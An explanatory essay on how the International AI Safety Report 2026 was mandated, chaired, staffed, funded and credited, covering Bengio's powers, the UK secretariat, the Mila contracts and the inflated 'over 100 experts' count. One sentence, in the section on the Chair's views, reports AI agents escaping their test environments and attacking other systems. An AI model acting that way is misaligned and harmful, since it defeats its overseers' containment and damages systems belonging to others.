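# How the International AI Safety Report 2026 was commissioned, written and governed

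## What the report is and what governments asked for at Bletchley Park

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how people can manage those risks. Independent researchers write it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and a panel of government nominees advises him. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a few weeks before an AI summit in India. The UK government commissioned the work at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the other governments there agreed to support it.

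The UK government and the report itself often describe it as having a "mandate" from those governments. The text behind this description is short and more modest than "mandate" suggests.

The report is about general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as opposed to ones with a single function or domain. Chatbots are the familiar example, but the category also includes image and video generators, models that control robots, and AI agents, which carry out work on a computer with limited human oversight. A program that only filters spam is not included. Some cases are a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of that type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

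The series up to the 2026 edition runs as follows:

- 17 May 2024: the Interim Report, a preliminary version of the first edition, for the AI summit in Seoul.
- 29 January 2025: the first edition, for the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- October 2025: the First Key Update, a short report on new capabilities and what they imply for risks.
- November 2025: the Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management.
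- 3 February 2026: the 2026 edition, for the AI Impact Summit in India.

### From Sunak's proposal to the summit

The UK Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, made the idea public in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that governments had no shared understanding of the risks of AI and could not hope to address them together without one. He said he would propose a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments.

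On the summit's first day, 1 November, the countries present agreed a general statement on AI risk, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They undertook to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks at the frontier of AI, and to sustain it as capabilities grew. The report would later serve this aim, though the declaration does not mention a report. The countries also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

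The report came out of the summit's second day. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described that day six days later to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said there were two parallel sessions. Sunak chaired one on the safety testing of AI models, for "like-minded" countries only. The UK's technology secretary chaired the other, to which ministers from all the countries were invited. Its core output was the agreement on the report. China attended that session and signed up.

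Sunak (2023) announced the result the same day in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, saying that "the whole international community" had agreed to his proposal and that every country had committed to nominate experts. The first claim was exaggerated, since most of the world's governments were not at Bletchley Park. The second described a real but modest commitment, and Clifford described it more modestly still, saying that the UK had asked each country to nominate people.

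### The mandate, clause by clause

The UK government's *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023) sets out what the governments agreed to support. The "Chair" is the United Kingdom as chair of the summit, not Bengio. The statement is a few paragraphs long, and nearly every later feature of the report originates in one of its clauses.

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support the development of an international, independent and inclusive "State of the ..." report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

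The report was to cover only the latest research on frontier AI models. Governments had agreed on a definition of "frontier AI" just the day before, in the Bletchley Declaration. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as some narrow AI, meaning specialised systems, that could cause harm. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the Interim Report, restricted the focus to general-purpose AI because its capabilities had advanced particularly rapidly, and both full editions have kept to that. The report can therefore leave out dangerous specialised systems that the Bletchley definition covers, although it interprets its scope generously enough to include some specialised models, such as AlphaFold 3. "General-purpose AI" is also broader than "frontier AI" in one respect, since it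 includes old, weak chatbots. This matters less in practice, because the report concentrates on the most capable systems.

The clause on scope limits which kind of AI the report covers but not which harms. This was probably deliberate, because the summit had not settled which harms counted. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants differed on which risks to put first, and many wanted governments to tackle present harms, such as discrimination and false information, as urgently as risks at the frontier. Clifford told the committee that whether bias and unequal economic effects were "safety" issues remained one of the big unanswered questions. The first edition could therefore include sections on bias, privacy and copyright within the scope governments had agreed.

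The report was to summarise the best existing research and point out where more research was needed, "rather than producing new material".

The report was also meant to inform policymaking at home and internationally without making policy or regulatory recommendations. The UK government repeated the ban three months later in its rules for making the report, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and added that reports would be neutral on policy issues. The wording in the editions themselves is slightly weaker. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that it makes no "specific policy recommendations", which leaves some room for general ones. Each section of that edition also includes a passage on the key challenges for policymakers, which advises them on what to worry about, though not on what to do.

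The clauses on who would produce the report depart furthest from Sunak's first idea. In his October speech, the panel of nominees was to publish the report. The statement a week later said that the UK had commissioned Bengio to chair it with support from a group of leading AI academics, and that a panel of representatives from the summit countries and other partner countries would *advise*. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. On 8 November, Clifford still described an arrangement closer to the October plan, telling the committee that the scientific expertise would come from the panel, while a small secretariat would "physically type the report". Under the rules of February 2024, the Chair, rather than governments, appoints the writing group, and the panel comments on its drafts.

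The UK's documents differ slightly on who picked the Chair. According to the statement, the UK commissioned Bengio "as host". According to a UK government press release from the same day, countries had agreed he would lead the work. Both accounts can be true if the UK chose him and the other countries did not object. The Chair's Summary names the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as the body that commissioned the work.

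The UK also committed to setting up the secretariat, the administrative staff who would support the Chair and the panel. It set a deadline of publication before the next summit, which South Korea was to host about six months later. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, asked Clifford whether a text that 28 people had to agree on would be out of date immediately. Clifford replied that this worry had led the UK to push for a summit after six months rather than twelve. He said that international bodies usually take a long time, and that the UK had wanted Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and was willing to agree to the date.

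The report was also meant to complement the work of the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, and to inform the UN's advisory body on AI.

The statement lacks several things one would expect in the founding document of an international body. It has no budget, no procedure for disagreements, no rule on who approves the final text, and no provision for a second report.

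### What kind of mandate this is

Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the "State of the Science" statement is binding. When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the Declaration was, Clifford answered that it was a communiqué and "not a treaty", with no formal obligations beyond its being a public statement. The "State of the Science" statement of 2 November is weaker still in form, because it is the host's account of what the other countries agreed to, whereas in the Declaration the countries speak for themselves ("we resolve", "we affirm"). An editor's note at the end of the statement lists "the countries represented". The UK government's landing page, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), files the statement as a British policy paper.

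Descriptions of the agreement have grown stronger over time. In the 2023 Chair's Summary, the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative". The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), states that they agreed to support the report's creation, which is close to the original wording. But the UK government's press release for that edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, describes the report as "mandated by more than 30 countries".

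The verb is strong, and the number is also wrong. The list under the statement has thirty entries, including the European Union, so 29 countries agreed to support the report. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, DSIT wrote of "the 30 nations" at the summit, which is correct only because an editor's note allows "countries" to include international organisations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, credits the UK with leading 28 countries and the EU in launching the report. The Declaration also has 28 countries, and Mexico is not among them. The 2026 edition's advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio and colleagues correctly describe the panel as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations", but "more than 30 countries" would be wrong.

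The mandate was more than a British project, since ministers from the United States and China, who agree on little about technology, both supported it. The governments had promised only to nominate experts to the panel, and by 1 February 2024 thirty countries, the EU and the UN had done so, as the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced. This was a small commitment that left them free to ignore everything the report found, which probably helps to explain why they all agreed. The editions also state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. "Mandate" is a fair word if it means political permission for the UK to commission a report in everyone's name, but it is misleading if it suggests that thirty governments gave an instruction and answer for the result.

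### How one report became a series

The statement of 2 November refers throughout to "the Report", in the singular, and gives one publication date. But there were hints that more reports would follow. The understanding was to be *sustained* as capabilities increased, which a single document cannot do for long, and Sunak referred to the "inaugural report" in his closing speech.

Under the rules of February 2024, the first report would appear in two versions, one in the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one in the fourth. The secretariat was to explore options for reports beyond 2024, with the aim of announcing a plan before the second version came out. The UK was also to review and update the rules before any further reports. The first version appeared on time, in May 2024. The second was delayed until 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

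The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first edition's web page, states that the UK and participating countries had agreed that the UK would keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a suitable long-term international home for the report, and that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025. The press release for the first edition adds that talks in several forums, including the UN's Global Digital Compact and the network of national AI safety institutes, would inform the choice of home. Neither document names the countries in the agreement or gives a deadline for finding a home. By July 2025 a second edition was official and would build on the content of the first, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the web page for the panel and the rules.

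The Key Updates came from a problem that Bell had raised at the start, and the 2023 statement did not provide for them. Bengio wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) that AI was changing too quickly for one publication a year, with significant changes occurring within months and sometimes weeks. The first update covered capabilities and risks. A month later, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered what researchers, companies and governments were doing about them.

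The nations at Bletchley Park agreed to support one report, so the series rests on a second agreement, about which much less is public. The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) blurs the two agreements by stating that these nations mandated the "report series". The report's introductory pages are more careful, stating that the series followed the summit and that the second report "builds on the mandate" from 2023.

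### The changes of name

The report has had several names. Sunak's "State of AI Science" report became the "State of the Science" report within a week. On 1 February 2024 the UK government renamed it the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, in a press release whose headline already used the shorter "International AI Safety Report".

The title had changed again by 17 May, when the Interim Report came out. The cover and the UK government's web page for the report now called it the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio's foreword still used the February name, while the foreword by South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, used a shorter one that had not yet been adopted, the *International AI Safety Report*. This became the official title with the first edition in January 2025, which kept the Interim Report's title as a subtitle. The report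 has since moved from the UK government's website to its own. Its oldest name survives only in the DSIT mailbox for questions about the 2026 edition, which is called "AI State of Science".

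## The Chair and the secretariat: who decides and who pays

Bengio makes the final decisions on what the report covers, who writes it and what the final text says. The UK government appoints him, employs most of the administrative staff and pays for the writing. The report's claim to independence rests on this division of power. That claim is mostly justified, but the report depends on one government's goodwill more than readers might expect of an international report.

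### The rules of February 2024

The division between the Chair and the secretariat comes from the UK government's rules for making the report, a 33-paragraph document called the principles and procedures. According to the government's web page for the first edition, the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees agreed to these rules.

The Chair has final authority over the report's scope, content and final wording, and over who belongs to the writing group. He also appoints the Senior Advisers, leading researchers who guide the writers and review drafts, and he chairs the panel's meetings. If the panel cannot agree, he decides. The rules contain no step at which the panel, the UK or any other government approves the text.

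The secretariat handles administration and is responsible for getting the report out on time. It recruits the writers, though the Chair chooses them. It sets up and convenes the panel, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the Chair on all his duties, including choosing writers and making the report suitable for a policy audience. The Chair can overrule the secretariat on all of this, but some of the work gives it influence over the report. When it turns comments from thirty governments into a list of edits, it can affect which comments the writers take seriously, and its advice about a policy audience can easily become advice about emphasis.

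The rules do not cover how to choose or remove a Chair, how long a Chair serves, or who funds the work. They address conflicts of interest only by requiring reports to be transparent about contributors' interests. Under the rules, the process should be open and publicly known, subject to "government confidentiality and security classification issues".

### Whether the rules still apply

Taken literally, most of the rules lapsed in January 2025, because paragraph 15 limits everything after it to the two versions of the first report, which became the Interim Report and the first edition. The Chair's powers, the secretariat's duties and the procedure for disputes all come after that paragraph. Only the objectives, the general principles and the plans for timing, which include the promised review of the rules, come before it.

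The UK government does not seem to have published an updated version of the rules. Its web page for the rules and Bengio's advisory panel has a log of changes up to 4 July 2025, when the planning phase of the 2026 edition was nearly over. The only change in the log is a new list of panel members. The rules provide for a UN nominee but not for the OECD nominee now on the panel. The government may have reviewed the rules privately and decided to leave them unchanged.

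In practice Bengio kept his powers. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), an April procurement notice, lists his tasks for the new edition: determining the final scope, selecting the writers and Senior Advisers, managing the drafting and reviewing the report. It also lists a task that is not in the rules, promoting the report to policymakers, at summits and in the media.

The 2026 edition describes the arrangement a little differently. Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the Chair's leadership, but also that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. The quoted phrase may only describe how the work went. Without updated rules, it is not publicly settled who would have the final say if the Chair and the writers disagreed, though it would almost certainly be the Chair, who picked them.

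### Bengio and his appointment

The UK chose Bengio in November 2023 for his standing and his willingness to work fast. He was then a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, a large AI research institute in the same city, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. He is still a professor at the university, but by February 2026 he was Mila's scientific adviser rather than its director, PR Newswire reported. His main new post is at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in June 2025 and leads as scientific director. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without having its own goals and could be used as a check on AI agents. It started with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, several of whom had already funded work on existential risk from AI. Since March 2026 he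 has also co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Bengio has warned since 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he has become blunter. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called the dangers "real and imminent" and accused a handful of companies and countries of taking reckless risks with humanity's fate. He asked governments to license frontier AI, as they license medicines and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. The report is not allowed to make such recommendations.

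One British minister has the power to appoint the Chair. Bengio told Mila in 2023 that the UK government had appointed him, and DSIT calls him a "direct Ministerial Appointment". His first term covered the Interim Report and the first edition. In April 2025, three months after the announcement that he would stay on, DSIT wrote that the Secretary of State had agreed to extend his appointment by 12 months for the 2026 edition. The notice mentions only the minister's consent, though other countries may have been consulted informally.

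The report's future is unclear, because a third edition would need a new or renewed Chair and a different department to commission it. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an essay on Bengio's overlapping public roles, his last documented term ended on 31 March 2026, and there is no sign of a renewal. DSIT, the department that appointed him, has been disbanded, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that peers were questioning the new government about this. By September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was working from the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to the address on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to him from a committee chair.

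### The secretariat and the money

The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists fourteen people in its secretariat. The UK government employs nine of them at its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models and researches how to make them safe. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute when the work began. The other five work at Mila and are close to the Chair, Bengio. One of them is also the operations lead in his office, according to the contact details on his website.

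The UK has published two contracts for the report, both awarded to Mila without competition, but it has not published an overall budget.

The first contract was worth £200,000 and covered the Interim Report and the first edition. The UK government concluded it on 16 August 2024, three months after the Interim Report came out, and explained that for "technical reasons" only Mila could supply the services. The second contract was worth £720,000 and was for the 2026 edition. In the award notice of May 2025, DSIT dated it from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. That period also includes both Key Updates, although only the main report appears in the notices. The money was to pay for technical specialists to write the content, and for designers, proofreaders, copyeditors and people to check the language.

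The two contracts add up to £920,000 over about two years. The full cost is higher because it includes the salaries of the civil servants in the secretariat, for which there is no separate figure. AISI, the host institute, puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year, and the larger contract equals about one percent of that.

DSIT said the money had to go through Mila because the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair. It thought that contracts with his own institute would give them a direct link to him that no other organisation could offer. This arrangement has some merit as a way to keep the writers independent, because civil servants would have owed their first loyalty to ministers. Mila also seems mainly to handle the writers' pay. Only one of the 33 writers in the 2026 edition lists Mila as an affiliation, and none lists LawZero.

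But under this arrangement, an institute received a contract without competition because its founder was the Chair. DSIT confirmed in the notice that it had prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that British procurement law requires. According to Kahl, when a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that the assessment exists. Nobody outside government can therefore check whether the assessment is thorough.

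### Independence from the UK government

The first evidence for the report's independence is a UK government document that gives a scientist final authority over the text and reserves no veto for the government. Bengio and colleagues repeat in the 2026 edition that the writers had full discretion. A disclaimer separates the report from the views of governments, and also from those of the Chair and every individual writer and adviser. The disclaimer cannot prove that governments stayed out of the drafting, but it stops the UK from presenting the findings as agreed policy and leaves other governments free to disagree.

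The UK went further on the web page for Bengio's first edition, claiming that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This cannot be literally true, because government nominees and companies commented on drafts and, according to the same page, the Chair and writers included feedback where needed. The UK presumably meant that no government or company could insist on a change.

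The report carries many signs of British ownership, but most are weak evidence of British control. The 2026 edition is number DSIT 2026/001 in the department's research series, and Bengio's Second Key Update is DSIT 2025/042. These numbers show only that the department filed the reports. The copyright line reads "Crown owned 2026", meaning that the British state owns the text. The rules had provided for Crown ownership of the first report only, so this is another arrangement that continued without a published decision. In British practice, "Crown owned" usually means that outsiders wrote a work and transferred the rights, which fits the official account of how the report is made. The licence also lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. Ownership would matter more before publication, because an owner can in principle decline to publish, and the rules do not forbid this.

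British institutions have not been consistent about whose report it is. The UK government classified the Interim Report as "Research and analysis", but the first edition as an "Independent report". In May 2024 AISI presented the Interim Report as the third of its own products, alongside its software for testing AI models. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* called the first edition a "U.K. government report". In the 2026 edition, Narayan writes that he is "delighted to present this Report" in a foreword placed directly after Bengio's and before one by an Indian minister. More recently the report has become somewhat more separate from the UK. The press release for the 2026 edition, for example, came from the Office of the Chair in Montréal.

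The UK's control over appointments and money is a more serious concern. The minister extended Bengio's term by only a year, and the contract that paid the writers ended less than two months after publication. A government that disliked one edition could decline to fund the next or choose a more agreeable Chair. There is no public evidence that the UK has threatened to do either, and its leverage over Bengio is limited. The report is useful to the UK largely because of his reputation, and a public quarrel with him would hurt the government more than an awkward finding would. The government would have more leverage over a less famous successor.

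Bengio also has ties to AISI outside the report. Kahl points out that Bengio joined the advisory board of AISI's Alignment Project in July 2025, while he was Chair. The programme funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 it was funding 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero. The government told the House of Lords that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, and that the advisory board had no role in choosing which projects to fund. It did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared or whether any had stood aside.

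The grant goes to LawZero, not Bengio personally, and Kahl says he is questioning institutions, not accusing Bengio. But AISI supplied most of the report's secretariat while agreeing to fund the Chair's other work. Each arrangement may be proper on its own. Kahl complains that no institution has shown that it considered them together, and this seems right. The government could easily address this by publishing a summary of the conflicts assessment and the declarations of interest.

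### The Chair's own views

A Chair entirely free of government could still tilt the text towards his own opinions. The rules that protect Bengio from governments make this easier, since nobody can overrule him. LawZero also gives him an institutional interest, because the case for funding its research gets stronger as people take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously.

Bengio tries to keep his roles apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he answered some questions as a researcher rather than as Chair. For example, he said as a researcher that he thought countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, and that he did not know whether anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. But he did not make that distinction when he said that AI was advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, and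 that this put the ball "in the hands of the policymakers". He was calling on policymakers to act, though he did not recommend a specific policy. Few readers will keep track of which role he is speaking in.

Collective authorship offers some protection against the Chair's own views dominating the report. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser, are Princeton computer scientists who have argued together that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Another adviser, the economist Daron Acemoglu, has predicted only modest economic gains from AI over the coming years. The advisers also include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who broadly share Bengio's fears, but the sceptics are prominent enough that they could damage the report's reputation by resigning or complaining in public. Still, Bengio had the final say on who took part, the advisers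 cannot block anything, and under the disclaimer, being listed does not imply agreement with the text.

The report's text is better evidence, and it is much milder than Bengio's speech to the Security Council. The speech came seven months later, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments and attacked other systems, so the comparison is not quite fair. Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. They warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Loss of control gets one of the eight sections on risks, about eight pages in a chapter of about fifty. Concentration of power, which Bengio named in his speech as one of three global threats and described to Transformer as neglected, has no section of its own. Bengio would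 probably have given it one if he were using the report to promote his own concerns.

An effect on the report's scope is harder to rule out. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. These are closer to what Bengio talks about in public. In his foreword he attributes the change to "extensive consultation" and to a wish to complement other work, including that of the UN's panel. This is sensible and may be the whole explanation. But the Chair decides the scope, and treating each included risk in a balanced way would not correct for a slanted choice of which risks to include.

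## The writers and Senior Advisers, and what "over 100 experts" counts

Thirty-three people drafted the 2026 edition under Bengio's leadership, and 24 Senior Advisers reviewed their drafts. The publicity mostly uses a larger figure, "over 100 experts", and sometimes wrongly calls all of them authors. This obscures who did what, which matters more than the total for judging whose views shaped the text.

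### The writing team

Bengio and colleagues divide the writers into four ranks. The two lead writers are Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Clare previously oversaw research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British think tank. Before that he studied conflict risks and the geopolitics of AI, according to his GovAI staff profile, *Stephen Clare*. The report lists him as "Independent". Prunkl is a philosopher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

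The three chapter leads below them are Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Ben Bucknall of Oxford and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a French nonprofit. The report has three chapters, so each presumably led one. Then there are four core writers (Shalaleh Rismani, Conor McGlynn, Nestor Maslej and Philip Fox) and a writing group of 24.

Bengio and colleagues do not explain how a core writer differs from a member of the writing group, but the staffing of the two Key Updates suggests an answer. All nine people in the top three ranks worked on both updates, while the writing group changed with the subject. Sam Manning and Charlotte Stix worked only on the First Key Update, about capabilities and risks, and Stephen Casper and Jessica Newman worked only on the Second, about safeguards and risk management. The nine seem to have worked on the project throughout the year, with specialists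 contributing parts of it.

Clare gave a similar account at a panel discussion in February 2026, where he said that more than 30 experts had written different sections, according to the transcript, Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The report has 16 sections, or about one for every two writers. Casper, for example, led the section on technical safeguards while finishing a doctorate at MIT, he and Clare said on a podcast from the American think tank CSIS, transcribed in StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026).

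The list of contributors does not match names to sections, so readers can rarely tell who wrote what. This is a weakness because the February 2024 rules call for openness about contributors' interests, and a writer's interests matter most in the section they wrote.

### The Senior Advisers

Under the UK government's rules, the Senior Advisers give the writers "direction, advice, and support". In practice they review the text but do not draft it. Bengio and colleagues describe them as one of the groups that comment on a consolidated draft, after outside specialists have read earlier drafts.

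The advisers' comments may still count for more than those of other reviewers. Casper recalled on the podcast, a little vaguely, that the writers had to incorporate some feedback from the report's chairs and advisers but could reject feedback from companies and governments. Bengio has the final say, so the advisers' influence depends on him.

The best-known adviser is Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for research on how political and economic institutions make countries rich or poor.

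Both men were also advisers to the first edition in January 2025, but Bengio's Interim Report of May 2024 does not list them. Each won his Nobel Prize between the two reports.

The other advisers include:

- Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.
- Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a Turing Award winner.
- Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office for part of the Biden administration.
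- Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book on exaggerated claims about AI, with Sayash Kapoor.

It is easy to misunderstand who wrote the report because the advisers are much more famous than the writers, some of whom are still students. The Carnegie Endowment's page for the 2026 edition has the byline "By Scott Singer and Jane Munga", naming two of the think tank's staff. Singer was one of the 24 members of the writing group, but Munga was a Senior Adviser.

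The report's recommended citation has the same problem. It lists Bengio, the lead writers and the chapter leads first, then the other writers in alphabetical order, then the Senior Advisers and finally the government-nominated panel, with nothing to mark where the writers end. The rules provided "shared credit as contributors" for writers and advisers, which partly explains the list, but not for the panel. Anyone who copies the full citation therefore credits 32 panel nominees as authors, although their official role was to give "technical feedback only".

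### Counting the experts

The first edition gave an exact figure of 96 experts, which is the sum of the Chair, the writers, the Senior Advisers and the panel. The same sum for the 2026 edition is 90.

| | Interim Report (2024) | First edition (2025) | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writers, including leads | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior Advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 | 32 |
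| Sum of the lists | 76 | 96 | 90 |
| Published figure | 75 | 96 | "over 100" |

The published figure for the Interim Report is one lower than the sum, probably because it leaves out the Chair. For the 2026 report, the published figure grew even though the official team shrank by six people.

Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the first edition, can reasonably be added to the 90. The 2026 edition lists them separately, as advisers to the Chair. Including them brings the total to 92, which matches the number of authors in Bengio's entry for the report in an online repository of papers, dated 24 February 2026.

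The recommended citation has 93 names. The extra one is Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who advised on the Interim Report and the first edition. He is not in the 2026 list of Senior Advisers, in either Key Update, or in the repository entry. His name is almost certainly a leftover. The version of the citation for reference software still has the label "ISRSAA2026", from the initials of the report's old title, so someone probably adapted the first edition's citation and forgot to remove him.

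No version of this count reaches 100. Sources also differ on what the experts did. In the press release, PR Newswire described the report as "authored by" over 100 independent experts. Bengio and colleagues write more carefully that a team of over 30 wrote the report and that over 100 experts "guided its development". This description is better, but it requires a broad definition of guidance, because the Senior Advisers, the panel and the two advisers to the Chair total only 58 people.

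The report does not define "over 100 experts", so any of several explanations could be right. The most natural is that the figure includes the 71 people whom the report thanks as informal reviewers, which would raise the number who guided it to 129. Adding the 14 members of the secretariat to the 92 would give 106, but most of the secretariat are British civil servants with administrative jobs, and it would be odd to call them independent experts. Clare has said that hundreds of people reviewed the report, presumably including staff at the companies and civil society groups that commented.

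The phrase may also have been kept from earlier publicity without a new count. The UK government's web page for Bengio's first edition had already rounded 96 experts up to 100 and described them all as having written the report. By October 2025, more than three months before the 2026 edition came out, the report's website had "written by over 100 independent experts". This was true of the series as a whole if "written" meant "contributed to", because the First Key Update had added 11 writers who had not worked on the first edition, bringing the total to 107.

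The inflated number matters because it suggests that 100 people agreed on the text. About a third of that number wrote it, and under the disclaimer even they do not necessarily agree with all of it. "Written by 33 experts and reviewed by well over 100" would be accurate. Other organisations have also misreported the claim. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, describes all 100 experts as "nominated by" countries and international organisations, when only the 32 panel members were. The Australian government's page on the 2026 edition calls four Australian organisations that reviewed a draft "contributors".

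### Who left and who stayed

Thirteen of the 33 writers had written for the first edition. The change was greatest in the top three ranks, where only one of the nine people, Fox, had worked on the first edition. Four members of the writing group have written for the Interim Report and both full editions: Casper, Rishi Bommasani, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng.

Nine of the first edition's 32 Senior Advisers left, and the only newcomer is Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Bengio and his advisers therefore remember more about how the last edition was made than most of the new edition's writers do. This arrangement is sensible if the advisers read closely, because new writers are less likely to defend old text and experienced reviewers can tell them what went wrong last time.

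Mindermann and Privitera also provided some continuity. Mindermann had been scientific lead, and Privitera lead writer, for both the Interim Report and the first edition. The 2026 edition lists them as advisers to the Chair during planning, from February to July 2025, and as consultants to the team after that. But both Key Updates list them in the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026". They seem to have run the new edition until Clare and Prunkl took over, so "adviser" may understate their role.

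Some of the writers who left specialize in subjects that the second edition drops. Emma Strubell studies the energy use of AI, Shayne Longpre the sources and licensing of training data, and Deborah Raji bias in AI systems. All three wrote for the first edition but not the second. Bengio had less need of them after narrowing the report's scope, and some writers may have been too busy to return. Three other former writers, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, came back as informal reviewers. Still, the narrower scope left the team with fewer people who mainly study the harm AI already does.

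### Where the writers work

The rules call for experts with "a breadth of views" and, where relevant, a diversity of backgrounds. The writers' employers are a rough measure of both.

| Type of employer | US | UK | Canada | Continental Europe | China | No country assigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| AI safety and governance organisations | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
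| Research institutes and public agencies | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| General think tanks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 33 |

The countries are where the employers are headquartered, which can differ from a writer's nationality or home. The three people who were not assigned a country are the two independent writers, Girish Sastry and Clare, and Raymond Douglas of Telic Research.

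At least 29 of the 33 writers work for organisations in North America or Europe. The one clear exception is Ng, whose employer, Concordia AI, is in Beijing. The Senior Advisers are a little more spread out, with two at Tsinghua and one each at universities in Brazil and Chile, but they too have become less international. The nine who left included people who were working in Nigeria, Hong Kong and South Korea when they joined.

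This concentration exists partly because a large share of research on the most capable AI systems happens in the United States and Britain. But that does not explain why China, home to many of the strongest AI developers outside America, has only one writer, or justify the lack of writers from countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. The first edition's section on the global divide in AI research and development is missing from the second. The government-nominated panel is far more international, but it comments on a text that others have planned and written.

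Ten writers, or 30 percent, work for organisations that mainly study the safety, governance or future course of AI. By the same classification, the first edition had six out of 30, or 20 percent. The share from universities has fallen from 57 to 42 percent since then. The classification is debatable, and Clare would be an eleventh if his old job at GovAI counted.

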